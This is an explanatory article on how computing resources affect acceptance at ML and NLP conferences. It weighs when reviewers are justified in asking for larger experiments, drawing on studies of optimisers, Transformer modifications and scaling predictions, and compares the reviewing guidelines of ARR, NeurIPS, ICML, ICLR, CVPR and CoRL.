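Acceptance rates by track, the subject heading under which authors submit, allow a rough comparison. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* reports that language modelling is among the topics with the most GPU capability, and that syntax, sentiment analysis and discourse are among those with the least. The table shows the outcomes of direct submissions to the corresponding tracks at ACL 2023. Findings is a companion publication for sound papers that are not accepted to the main conference.

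| Track | Submissions | Main conference | Findings | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large language models | 252 | 28.2% | 21.0% | 49.2% |
| Discourse and pragmatics | 52 | 21.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |
| Sentiment, style and argument | 107 | 17.8% | 30.8% | 48.6% |
| Syntax | 69 | 23.2% | 21.7% | 44.9% |
| The three low-compute tracks together | 228 | 20.2% | 28.9% | 49.1% |

At ACL 2023, papers on low-compute topics were accepted to either the main conference or Findings just as often as papers on large language models, but fewer of them reached the main conference. The conference had replaced its single overall score with separate scores for soundness and excitement. Rogers and colleagues wanted any sound paper to appear at least in Findings and the most exciting ones to fill the main conference. The acceptance rates are consistent with low-compute papers being judged equally sound but less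 exciting.

The pattern is suggestive at best. A gap of eight points between groups of this size is only slightly larger than chance would often produce, and picking three tracks out of 26 to compare makes such a gap more likely. ACL 2023 also took place within a year of ChatGPT's release, when large language models would have excited reviewers however much compute they used. And a track is a poor guide to a paper's compute, because someone can submit to the track on large language models after only sending questions to an existing model.

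### Four explanations of a correlation

If the correlation at CVPR is as strong as the newsletter suggests, reviewers who reward scale could explain it. They might be impressed by a large model for its own sake, or they might reasonably find a result more convincing when it holds at a larger size. They might also reward scale during the rebuttal, when a well-equipped group can run a costly experiment that a poorer group cannot. CVPR collected its form before authors saw their reviews, so the form doesn't include compute spent on rebuttals. To measure the effect of rebuttal experiments, a researcher would have to track the scores of papers that received a costly request and compare those whose authors ran the experiment with those whose authors could not.

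More compute also lets a group test more ideas, as the newsletter's author argues. If each idea has a one-in-five chance of working, a group that can test two ideas has a 36% chance of at least one success, and a group that can test ten has an 89% chance. The second group will write more good papers even if reviewers ignore compute. Some of its extra successes may be flukes, however. If a useless idea has a 5% chance of looking good by accident, a group that tests ten useless ideas has a 40% chance of at least one false success.

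Laboratories with more chips tend to have other advantages. They can afford engineers and better data, and their students can ask experienced colleagues to read a draft. Reviewers who guess who wrote a paper may also be biased towards a well-known laboratory. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* adjusted for the authors' earlier citations, the team's experience, the institution's standing and whether the authors released code or data. This reduced the estimated effect of computing capability on citation rank from 3.1 to 2.7 points, so these factors accounted for about 15% of the association with citations. They may account for a quite different share of any association with acceptance, and citation records don't show how many engineers a group employs.

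Finally, papers on popular topics may tend to use more compute. Hao and colleagues identified 17.3% of accepted ICLR papers in 2024 as being about foundation models, but only 11.9% of rejected ones. If we assume for illustration that ICLR accepted 30% of all submissions, it accepted about 38% of the papers on foundation models and 29% of the rest. Papers on foundation models probably use more compute than the average paper, and many theoretical papers use almost none. Accepted papers would then use more compute on average even if reviewers ignored compute when comparing papers on the same topic.

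Three tests together would tell these explanations apart.

| If this alone explains the correlation | Same paper, small or large experiments | Compute by lottery | Comparison within one topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reward scale | Large version scores higher | Winners do better | Correlation remains |
| Compute allows more attempts | No difference | Winners do better | Correlation remains |
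| Richer labs have other advantages | No difference | No difference | Correlation remains |
| Topics differ | No difference | No difference | Correlation disappears |

For the test with two versions of a paper, researchers could recruit authors who have already run an experiment at both small and large scale. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, would read a version with the large experiment. The others would read a version that replaces it with another small experiment, so that both versions contain the same number of experiments. The reviews would have to be kept separate from the real decision, or some authors would lose a place at the conference because of the study. A higher score for the large version would show that reviewers reward scale, but not whether they are wrong to do so.

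A lottery would measure the effect of compute itself. A programme that gives away GPU time and has more qualified applicants than it can serve could draw the winners at random, then follow both winners and losers. The draw would balance talent, reputation and topic between the groups, provided that applicants named their topic beforehand. Any advantage for the winners would include both the benefit of more attempts and the reviewers' reaction to larger experiments, so the test with two versions is also needed to separate the two.

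The researchers running the lottery would need about 1,250 submissions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 25% to 30%. They would also have to count accepted papers per applicant, because extra compute can lead applicants to submit projects they would otherwise have abandoned.

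## When is a reviewer right to ask for a larger experiment?

A reviewer is right to ask for a larger experiment when the authors' experiments don't support their claim and no cheaper experiment would test it. When small experiments mislead, it is often because the authors chose poor training settings or ran too few repeats, and a larger model fixes neither problem. Whether a request is fair depends on what the reviewer suspects is wrong and on how widely the authors say their result holds.

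### Why small experiments mislead

Some improvements shrink as models grow. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. AdamW has long been the standard one for language models, but many researchers say their replacements are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW on models of four sizes. It measured speed by the number of training tokens needed to reach a given loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. After careful tuning, the fastest optimisers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

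Other methods stop working altogether at larger scale. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 published changes to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two beat the unmodified design after a correction for the number of comparisons. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed at 3 billion parameters, where all three training runs, each with a different random seed, collapsed between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Zhao and colleagues blame a known instability that worsens as a model gets more layers.

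A poorly tuned baseline can make a method look good at any model size. Several papers on new optimisers took the settings for their baseline, AdamW, from the published recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues used that recipe for a model with 100 million parameters and changed only the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. This made AdamW up to twice as fast, which is as much as most of the new optimisers were supposed to gain.

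Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, found the same fault in a comparison of weight decay schedules for Muon, a newer optimiser. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, and other researchers had reported that Muon works better if the decay weakens during training. Xin compared constant and weakening decay, first with shared settings and then with settings tuned for each. The table shows how much lower the loss was with weakening decay, in bits per byte of text. Active parameters are those the model uses for any one token.

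| Active parameters | Advantage, shared settings | Advantage, tuned settings | Share that survives tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15.0 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

About 90% of the advantage at the smallest size came from poor settings for the baseline. A reviewer who had asked only for larger models, with the same shared settings, would have seen the advantage shrink and might have concluded that larger models benefit less. With proper tuning, the advantage grows with model size. This growth is less certain than the tuning effect, because Xin trained models at the two larger sizes with one seed per setting, and some of the best settings lay outside the range she tried.

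Training the same model twice also gives different results, because researchers draw the starting parameters, the order of the data and the test examples at random. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured this variation on five tasks and found it about as large as the usual gap between successive published records. They then simulated researchers who run each method once and look for a gap of that size. These simulated researchers reported a false improvement about 10% of the time and missed a real one about 75% of the time.

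More runs of the same small experiment can reduce these errors. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend counting how often one method beats the other in paired runs and requiring it to win about 75% of them. In simulations, this cut the errors to about 5% and 30%. The most thorough procedure, which repeated the tuning for each of 100 runs, took 1,070 hours. Tuning once and varying everything else took 21 hours. On some tasks the faster procedure was as precise as the thorough one, but on others it was only about as precise as two thorough runs.

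The choice of data caused more variation than the starting parameters did, so asking for more seeds is often not the best request. In the hospital letters example, the new method leads the best published one by 1.1 percentage points. If the test set contains 1,000 letters, the standard error of each method's accuracy is also about 1.1 points. Labelling more test letters would reduce that error without any retraining.

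The best-known study of methods that fail to live up to their papers is *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021). The team rebuilt dozens of published modifications in one codebase, around a model with 223 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful gain. Those that helped were mostly minor changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, or methods first developed in the same codebase. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the rebuilt versions, and all six who replied confirmed that they were correct. Because the study is not about model size, a reviewer can cite it to ask for a fairer comparison, but not for a larger model.

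Zhao and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They included only modifications that somebody had already evaluated at half a billion parameters or more, and most brought no significant gain. Larger experiments in the original papers had evidently not been enough. However, Zhao and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters for every method, as Narang and colleagues generally did, which can hide a real improvement or create a false one.

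### How well small experiments predict large ones

Small experiments predict the direction of a large effect fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting its size or separating methods that are close together. The largest public test, *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), concerns the choice of training text. The researchers trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Ranking the collections by their results at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two collections at 1 billion about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The smaller models need only about 2% of the compute used by the 1-billion-parameter models. Eight ways of extrapolating from several small sizes did no better for the same compute.

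How often small models correctly predict the results of large ones depends heavily on the test. Magnusson and colleagues could predict results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about 100,000 times less compute than the large models took. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they could predict almost nothing until they used the large models themselves. When they scored the small models by the probability given to the correct answer, instead of by whether the models chose it, several benchmarks became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the compute.

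Even with an accuracy of 80%, the predictions could rank the worst of the 25 collections first. The collections make 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong, and we can't tell from the accuracy whether those pairs were nearly tied or far apart. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates the most that somebody could lose by trusting such a figure. If the worst collection moves to the top of an otherwise perfect ranking, only 24 of the 300 pairs are wrong, and the accuracy is still 92%. This is a worst case, and the calculation doesn't show how likely it is.

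How researchers train the small models can matter as much as the models' size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two datasets at 125 million parameters. With a standard learning rate, their ranking of 23 datasets at that size disagreed badly with the ranking at 1 billion parameters. With a far lower rate, the correlation rose above 0.95, even though the small model was no larger.

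Even a small change in model size can shift the best value of a setting. On all twelve text collections tested in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), the best number of times to repeat scarce training data was 48 for models with 35 million parameters and 32 for models with 50 million.

Zhao and colleagues' runs at 3 billion parameters also reproduced the direction of the effects but not their ranking. Seven changes that had looked promising at 1.2 billion all beat the baseline again, and two that had done badly did badly again. But the best of the seven at 1.2 billion came sixth at 3 billion. All seven were compared with the same single baseline run, so an unusually poor baseline run would have made all of them look better than they were.

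Companies also rely on small runs. *Predictable Scaling* (Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to two of Meta's recommendation models on reduced versions that needed 79% to 88% less compute. For the simpler model, the reduced version correctly ranked all six changes whose effects were larger than the noise. For the larger model, two of the three performance measures from the reduced version were off by about twice the noise until the team corrected them with a statistical model. That reduced version still needed about 120 training workers, compared with 1,024 for the original, so most universities could not run what counts as a small experiment at Meta.

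Researchers disagree about what to measure in a small model. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that performance on practical tasks followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends comparing models by their loss, on the assumption that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same abilities. Zhao and colleagues found a serious exception, a change to the Transformer's attention mechanism that raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy by 16 percentage points. Authors who change that mechanism should also test their models on practical tasks, which takes little extra compute after training.

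The newest evidence on optimisers is mixed. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that a variant of Muon kept a 20% to 30% speed-up over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters and finished with a lower loss at 8 billion. The 8-billion comparison consists of two runs with hand-picked settings, which is weak evidence by the standards of the first paper. Muon also beat AdamW on a model with 72 billion parameters in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026). But *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that a family of optimisers that had beaten AdamW with large batches lost that advantage on a larger model. A small experiment alone can't show whether a new optimiser will keep its advantage at a larger scale.

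### The case against asking

Every study could include more experiments, so a missing experiment is not in itself a fault. In *Meta-Reviewing for ACL-ARR (EMNLP)*, a blog post from 2024, an area chair complains that reviewers ask for more experiments "just because", often when they have found no weakness. The area chair wants reviewers to judge whether the existing experiments support the authors' claims. If they don't, reviewers should explain what is insufficient and why before proposing an experiment that would fix it. The area chair accepts that authors who claim that a new language model is state of the art after testing it only on five-year-old benchmarks should provide more evidence, but many worthwhile papers make no such claim.

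A second argument is that cheap experiments can answer more questions than reviewers assume. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with as few as 4 million parameters, each in under an hour on one GPU. They saw no dependable relationship between model size and loss when they tried 4 or 16 hyperparameter combinations per size, but with 256 they could predict the loss of models several times larger than any used for the fit. They attribute this to small models being unusually sensitive to their hyperparameters. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

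Larger models are therefore easier to tune, but this is a weak reason to ask for them because tuning them still takes far more compute. Random search needs about four tries to find a good setting at 134 million parameters and about thirteen at 4 million. One run at the larger size uses about as much compute as 1,000 runs at the smaller, so the whole search uses nearly 300 times as much. A search over 256 settings at 4 million parameters takes fewer than 256 GPU-hours, so a group with eight GPUs could finish it within a day and a half.

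Lourie and colleagues used these small models to revisit where in a Transformer to put the layers that keep its internal values in a stable range, a question that took the field almost three years to settle. They trained about 1,500 models with up to 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as five training runs at 1 billion parameters. The design that the field eventually adopted was easier to tune and reached lower losses over the range they tested. But they knew the accepted answer in advance, and their results did not settle what happens at much larger sizes. Depending on one statistical assumption, the rejected design would either stay behind or eventually overtake the other.

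A larger model may also fail to reveal a difference that exists. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that differences between carefully tuned designs can almost disappear at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, a scale that is already expensive for a university. As part of the remedy, it recommends better training data, which lets models learn more skills with the same compute.

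The third argument is that if reviewers require a large model for acceptance, groups with four GPUs have to give up whole subjects. Even well-equipped teams run short of compute. Zhao and colleagues at Tencent wanted to run four of their most promising methods with three seeds each, but the eight extra runs, about 1,000 chip-hours, exceeded their budget.

Large laboratories also may not answer the questions that small groups have. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* ranked two other optimisers above Muon, but Wen and colleagues tested one of those two and found Muon faster. They attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of data a model processes before each adjustment. They used large batches, which keep many chips busy. The other team apparently used one to eight GPUs, for which small batches can be preferable. A researcher with four GPUs may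 learn more from the smaller experiment.

The original authors don't have to run every test themselves. Muon's inventors introduced it in a blog post in 2024. Other groups then tested it on larger models, and Xin notes that Microsoft has since used it for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Muon would not be in use now if everyone had ignored it until its inventors could test it at that size.

Under this division of labour, conferences that accept every small result on the authors' own terms leave the checking to readers, and only two of the 19 modifications in Zhao and colleagues' study showed a clear gain at 1.2 billion parameters. Readers also tend to forget the conditions attached to a result. These problems are a good reason to hold authors to precise claims and well-tuned baselines, which a poor group can afford. They justify asking for a larger experiment only when the authors make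 a claim about scale.

### Five steps before making a costly request

A reviewer can work through the following steps before asking for an expensive experiment.

1. **Name the claim.** The reviewer finds the sentence in the paper that seems unsupported. If there is no such sentence, the experiment is a suggestion and should not lower the score.
2. **Name the missing evidence.** "Only small models" describes the experiments but does not identify a fault. "The gain may come from an untuned baseline" does, and so does "similar methods have lost their gain above a billion parameters."
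3. **Say which result would change the recommendation.** If the reviewer would recommend the same decision whatever the experiment showed, the authors would be wasting their compute.
4. **Find the cheapest adequate experiment.** This may be a better-tuned baseline, more runs, a finer measure or two intermediate sizes in place of one very large model.
5. **Otherwise, ask for a narrower claim.** If the authors cannot afford even the cheapest adequate experiment, they can limit the claim to what they have tested. The reviewer then judges whether the narrower paper is worth publishing.

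The fourth step takes some knowledge of why a method might fail. HybridNorm trained normally with 24 layers but collapsed with 28. If the number of layers was the cause, as Zhao and colleagues think, a much narrower model with 28 layers might have revealed the problem for a fraction of the cost. Some claims can't be tested cheaply, though. Authors who say their method keeps training stable across thousands of chips have to test it on thousands of chips or drop the claim.

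### An optimiser tested at 150 million parameters

Suppose a university group with four GPUs has invented an optimiser. On language models with 150 million parameters, AdamW needs 1.3 times as many training tokens to reach the same loss. A reviewer asks for the same comparison at 7 billion parameters. Under the earlier assumptions about how much compute a larger model needs, the possible experiments would take roughly this long.

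| Experiment | GPU-hours | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW at 150 million, 16 settings | 30 | 8 hours |
| Both optimisers at 300 and 600 million, four settings each | 300 | 3 days |
| Both optimisers at 1.2 billion, four settings each | 960 | 10 days |
| Both optimisers at 7 billion, one run each | 8,160 | 12 weeks |

In one version of the paper, the authors write that their optimiser is 1.3 times as fast as AdamW "for models of about 150 million parameters", and they repeat the limit in the abstract. The request for an experiment at 7 billion parameters then fails at the third step, because the claim would be just as true whether the speed-up at that size was 1.3, 1.0 or 2.0. The reviewer and the authors may be curious about the result, but it doesn't affect whether the paper is sound.

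The reviewer can still question the small experiment. Wen and colleagues doubled AdamW's speed with one change to a common recipe, so a 1.3-times speedup over AdamW could easily come from poor AdamW settings. If AdamW caught up after a search over 16 settings, the paper's main result would no longer hold. That search can be run in one night, and it could weaken the claim more than two runs at 7 billion parameters.

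The reviewer can also ask whether "fast" means needing less data or less training time. The authors probably have the running times in their logs, so they could answer without training anything. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 comparisons with equal amounts of data, but on language models AdamW was ahead for equal training time, because each of Muon's steps took longer. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon similarly lost its advantage on image generators with up to 15 billion parameters. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* also limits its claim by explicitly excluding rankings at large scale.

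In the other version, the same authors have the same results but write that their optimiser "trains language models 1.3 times faster than AdamW". This claim covers models hundreds of times larger than any they trained, and Wen and colleagues saw such advantages shrink over a much smaller range of sizes. The reviewer can now point to the missing experiment at larger sizes and explain that the main claim would be wrong if the speed-up there fell from 1.3 to 1.1.

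It is therefore fair to ask for evidence at a larger size, but 7 billion parameters is a poor place to start. With one run for each optimiser, a difference could come from chance or bad settings, and the authors would need twelve weeks to get that result. A comparison at 300 and 600 million parameters fits into a one-week rebuttal. If the speed-up falls steadily from 150 to 300 to 600 million, the authors have to withdraw the general claim. If it stays near 1.3, they have good evidence for models up to 600 million parameters and can reasonably expect a similar speed-up in somewhat larger ones, but not in models with 70 billion.

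A good request would let the authors choose between adding evidence and narrowing the claim. The reviewer might write that the abstract makes a claim about language models in general, that the experiments cover only one small size, and that the authors should either add two intermediate sizes or state the limit in the abstract. A group without spare compute can choose the second option. If the authors keep the general claim without adding evidence, the reviewer can fairly lower the score.

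Sometimes the narrower claim leaves too little to publish. Training on a quarter fewer tokens saves about half a GPU-hour on a model that takes two GPU-hours to train. If the paper offers nothing else, its value depends on whether the method also works for models that take much longer to train. Without that evidence, a reviewer may reasonably find the paper sound but unimportant. The reviewer should then rate its significance low and say so, rather than present the problem as a missing experiment, because the authors might spend weeks on a result that would not change the reviewer's mind.

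A limited result can still be valuable for other reasons. The authors may explain why the optimiser works, or show that a popular method seemed better only because its baseline was badly tuned. Their work may be meant for people who train small models, for example to run on phones. The result may also give laboratories with thousands of chips a promising idea to test at full size. Those laboratories can better judge whether a large run is worth the money if the authors have tuned the baseline thoroughly and measured the trend over several small sizes.

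## What do conferences tell reviewers about costly experiments?

Most large conferences tell reviewers that a paper needs enough evidence for its own claims and does not have to beat the state of the art. They say less about cost. CVPR tells reviewers to ask only for small experiments that an academic group could run during the rebuttal, and NeurIPS reminds reviewers that authors may lack the hardware. ICLR limits how far a new experiment may change the paper, and ICML has no rule on extra experiments. Of the five main sets of instructions, only the one from ACL Rolling Review (ARR) gives authors a code for reporting a reviewer who breaks the rule.

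### From the Efficient NLP policy to today's guidelines

By 2021 the executive committee of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) had appointed a working group to find ways to reduce the computation used in language research. *Efficient NLP policy document* (Arase, Blunsom and colleagues, 2021) called for action because the growth in compute was shutting much of the community out of experiments with the best models and using more and more energy. The group presented its main ideas at ACL's business meeting that year and gave members until 19 November to comment on its draft report. ACL (2022) put the policy online the following April.

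The recommendations were based partly on the survey by Lee and colleagues, in which most respondents wanted reviewers to justify requests for more experiments. Requiring this would mainly help with access, since it would spare small groups experiments they cannot run. It would probably save little energy, because a few respondents had most of the GPUs in the survey, and any large saving would have to come from how such people plan their own experiments. Four members of the working group, including Schwartz and Dodge, worked on both access and energy use at a seminar on policies and incentives for "more efficient and equitable NLP".

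The wording that reviewers now see grew out of a guide to reviewing for ARR by Anna Rogers and Isabelle Augenstein. Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki adapted the guide for the 2023 conference in *ACL’23 Peer Review Policies*. They used authors' complaints to compile a list of shortcuts that reviewers take to dismiss a paper. One of them was "The authors could also do [extra experiment X]". Rogers and colleagues replied that somebody can always think of another experiment, but a paper only needs sufficient evidence for its claim. They wrote that anything more belongs among the suggestions, not the reasons to reject.

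ARR has since added that a reviewer who strongly believes a claim needs the extra comparison must justify this in the review. Most survey respondents had supported a broader version of this duty. ARR does not explain where the addition came from, so a link with the survey is plausible but unproven.

The 2023 rules also made it easier for reviewers to see how much compute a paper had used. Authors had to fill in a checklist with a question on whether they had reported their total computational budget, for example in GPU-hours. The answer gives a reviewer some idea of the group's means, but not of how much more compute the group could obtain.

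### Six objections on ARR's list

ACL Rolling Review now lists 16 common objections, numbered H1 to H16, and tells reviewers to check their draft reviews against the list before submitting. An objection on the list may still be right in a particular case, but the reviewer has to reconsider it. Six of the objections affect how much compute a paper needs.

ARR considers the objection that a paper could include extra experiments (H13) especially damaging to short papers, which have four pages for a small, focused contribution. The entry places the burden of proof on the reviewer. In the earlier example, if the authors claim a speed-up only for small models, a reviewer who would like the optimiser tested at 7 billion parameters should say so under suggestions.

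**Comparison with a closed model (H14).** The makers of a closed model let people use it but do not publish its parameters or fully explain how they trained it. ARR accepts a request to compare with such a model only if the comparison bears directly on the paper's claim. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, which outsiders cannot check, and a high score would then mean little. ARR also objects to the assumption that researchers can only learn something from the best models, because many research questions require access to a model's inner workings. These arguments concern scientific value, and the entry doesn't mention that using closed models usually costs money, which can rule out large tests for a group without a budget.

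**Not state of the art (H5).** ARR regards a state-of-the-art result as neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution. A method may be worth publishing because it is more efficient, easier to interpret, fairer or useful in more settings. Falling short of the best result is a flaw only if the authors claim to have achieved it. Without this rule, authors might have to match the scale of the largest laboratories before anyone would consider their idea.

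**Too simple (H7).** A method's purpose is to solve a problem, and simple methods tend to be more robust and easier to deploy. Objecting that a method is too simple can also lead to more experiments, because authors who add components to make it look more substantial then need an ablation for each one.

ARR paraphrases objection H15 as "I would have written this paper differently." There are often several valid ways to study a question, and the one the authors chose is a weakness only if it prevents them from answering their question, if they describe the work misleadingly, or if the question isn't worth asking. A reviewer who wants a study of small models turned into a study of large ones is often asking for a different paper.

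**Limitations listed as weaknesses (H16).** ARR rejects papers without a limitations section, so every author has to list shortcomings. A reviewer who copies "we tested only small models" from that section into the reasons to reject penalises the authors for following the rules. Rogers and colleagues warned in 2023 that a field encourages hype if it rewards only the positive side of its research. A reviewer may still argue that a limitation invalidates the work, but has to give reasons.

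ARR balances these entries with a second list, of common faults in papers, which gives reviewers good grounds for many criticisms. The faults include badly tuned baselines, missing significance tests and unexplained choices of models. The list also includes claims that are broader than the evidence, such as a claim about language models in general that is based on models of one size. A reviewer could cite this entry against the broader version of the paper in the optimiser example.

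Another rule protects authors who have already done what reviewers wanted. When a revised paper returns to the same reviewers, they should not raise new issues unless the revision produced contradictory or questionable results. Without this rule, a group could spend two months on a larger experiment only to be asked for another. New reviewers may raise new problems, but they should present them as suggestions unless the problems are critical to the paper's soundness. ARR also warns first-round reviewers not to ask for many experiments if they dislike the paper so much that no result would change their minds.

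### The five sets of instructions side by side

The table combines ICLR's 2026 guide for reviewers with the guidelines for authors that ICLR issued for 2027.

| Venue | Extra experiments | State of the art | New results after the reviews | Advice or enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Rolling Review | Only a suggestion unless the reviewer shows that the claim depends on it | A fault only if the authors claim it | Authors can revise and resubmit | Authors can report a breach to the area chair |
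| NeurIPS 2026 | Reviewers explain what question the experiment would answer and remember that authors may lack compute | Area chairs should not expect it of new approaches | Allowed, but the decision rests on the original submission | Advice; area chairs can steer authors away from unreasonable requests |
| ICML 2026 | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule; replies should briefly clarify | No specific rule to enforce |
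| ICLR 2026–27 | Allowed if limited in scope | Falling short is not enough to reject | One extra page; reviewers may ignore large changes | Advice |
| CVPR 2026 | Only small ones that are feasible with academic resources | Falling short is not enough to reject | Reviewers should not penalise them | A formal motion, but no specific penalty |

CVPR has the strictest limit of the five. In 2018 the PAMI-TC, the technical committee behind the conference, passed a motion that reviewers should not request substantial additional experiments for the rebuttal or penalise authors for not supplying them. "Substantial" means as much work as a major revision would need. Reviewers may still ask for small experiments that are reasonable with academic resources, a phrase CVPR does not define.

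A survey by Khandelwal and colleagues gives a rough idea of what the rule could mean. The typical academic researcher in it could use four GPUs for days at a time. Authors at CVPR 2026 had a week, from 22 to 29 January, to write their rebuttals, and four GPUs running all week provide 672 GPU-hours. That is enough for the optimiser comparison at 300 and 600 million parameters, which takes about 300 GPU-hours, but not for the one at 1.2 billion, which takes 960. A group with one GPU could run neither. The rule would be easier to apply if it gave even a rough number.

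The ban on penalties is harder to apply than the ban on requests. A reviewer who thinks the submitted experiments do not support the claims has to lower the score. An area chair cannot easily distinguish this from penalizing a missing experiment unless the reviewer has identified the unsupported claim.

ICLR's rule limits the scope of new experiments. They should help to validate the results already in the submission and should not significantly change its content. But an experiment with a narrow scope can still be very expensive. Repeating a table with a model five times as large adds no new topic or method, but it can take about 25 times as much compute if the authors have to train the models from scratch.

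ICLR also leaves more room for such work. For the 2027 conference, authors could reply and revise their papers from 29 October to 11 November. In those two weeks, a group with four GPUs could finish the ten-day comparison at 1.2 billion parameters. ICLR also raised the page limit from nine to ten for this phase to fit new results and discussion. Authors therefore have good reason to run more experiments, and those with more chips can run larger ones.

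The first of two sample reviews in ICLR's guide may also encourage requests. The reviewer of a method for learning to control simulated machines would like to see it tested with and without its improvements on several tasks, a study of two of its settings, and a comparison of its running time with that of two rivals. These experiments are small, so they would probably take little work. But a reviewer who followed the same pattern for a paper on training language models could ask for months of work. The second sample review is a better example in one respect, because it lists some suggestions separately as not affecting the score.

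NeurIPS gives its area chairs a larger role than ARR does. A reviewer who suggests an experiment should explain what kind of question it would help to answer. This is a weaker test than ARR's, since an experiment can answer an interesting question that has no bearing on the authors' claim. But in the first meta-review, the area chair should also tell authors what to ignore, and the handbook's example is "unreasonable requests for additional experiments". Authors read this before they write their rebuttal, so they can avoid running those experiments. NeurIPS also reminds area chairs that new approaches cannot match the best results at first and that not every paper needs extensive computational experiments. A reviewer who reads only the instructions to reviewers will miss these two reminders.

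ICML gives reviewers only general principles. It asks them to check that the experiments test the authors' hypotheses and support their claims, and to judge this separately from the importance of the work. Reviewers should ask a question only if the answer would clear up a confusion, address a critical limitation or probably change their evaluation, and they should explain how different answers would affect that evaluation. A reviewer who follows this guidance will drop many costly requests, but it doesn't cover requests that would change the evaluation and that the authors cannot afford.

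All five venues also restrict demands for comparisons with recent work. ARR defines recent as less than three months before the deadline, and ICML and ICLR as about two months. CVPR tells reviewers not to reject a paper solely because it fails to beat a result that has appeared only as a preprint. NeurIPS does not allow rejection over a comparison with work that appeared after 1 March 2026, but still expects authors to compare their results with it as far as feasible. These rules save small groups a good deal of compute, and area chairs can enforce them easily just by checking a date.

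CVPR goes further with a 2024 motion on older methods that have no public code, data or trained models. A reviewer who wants the authors to rebuild such a method should justify the request if it is to influence the decision. The motion makes exceptions for small changes to methods with available code and for subfields where researchers routinely rebuild one another's methods.

NeurIPS, ICLR and CVPR can reject the papers of reviewers who review very badly, and ARR can bar such reviewers from submitting for a cycle. But the offences they list include placeholder reviews, very short or generic reviews and forbidden uses of AI. CVPR explicitly exempts differences of technical opinion. A long, polite review that asks for 50,000 GPU-hours would probably not count as an offence at any of them.

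### Exceptions for particular kinds of paper

In 2026 NeurIPS began to vary its review criteria by type of paper. Authors choose one of five contribution types, and reviewers must select the same type on their form to confirm they have read the matching guidelines. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise a theory paper for having no experiments. Papers inspired by a real-world use may rely on unusual datasets if the datasets fit that use. A paper reporting a negative result needs a deeper analysis, not just an experiment that failed.

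The Concept & Feasibility type is for ideas too large for one paper to validate fully. NeurIPS (2026) gives the example of capsule networks, a neural network design introduced in 2017. Its inventors tested it on images of handwritten digits and variations on them, without trying to explore how it would behave on every kind of data. Under the new guidelines, reviewers of such a paper should accept that the idea reaches further than the experiments, though the authors still need strong support for their claims.

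This type will not help most small groups, because NeurIPS sets a high bar for originality and significance. A careful study of an existing method on four GPUs would normally go under General, where NeurIPS expects most submissions. Reviewers of General papers may count improved efficiency as originality, but NeurIPS doesn't tell them in its guidelines to expect smaller experiments. Nobody can change the type after submission, so authors who overestimate the novelty of their idea are still held to the higher bar.

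Authors who submit to ACL Rolling Review can label a paper as work on low-compute settings and efficiency, as they could at ACL 2023. The label depends on the paper's topic rather than the authors' budget, so it covers a new way to train models with less compute but not a study of sarcasm that uses small models because the group has no others. H13 is better protection for a group like that.

### Conferences that ban requests

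Some smaller conferences have simpler rules. CoRL's *instruction for rebuttal*, an undated notice from the Conference on Robot Learning, tells authors that reviewers have been instructed not to request additional experiments. Authors may ignore any such request, and area chairs are not to penalise them for it. The rebuttal is for correcting errors and clarifying, not for presenting new results. MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, had a similar rule in 2025. When a reviewer at an orientation session asked about a promising method validated on a single small dataset, the organisers replied that reviewers could not ask for a test on another one.

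A ban is easy to understand, and nobody has to guess which experiments the authors have the resources to run. CoRL's version also removes an advantage that the larger conferences leave in place. At NeurIPS, ICLR and CVPR, a group with hundreds of chips can run a large experiment without being asked and present the result in its rebuttal. Spare chips are of little use at that stage if the rebuttal is not for new results.

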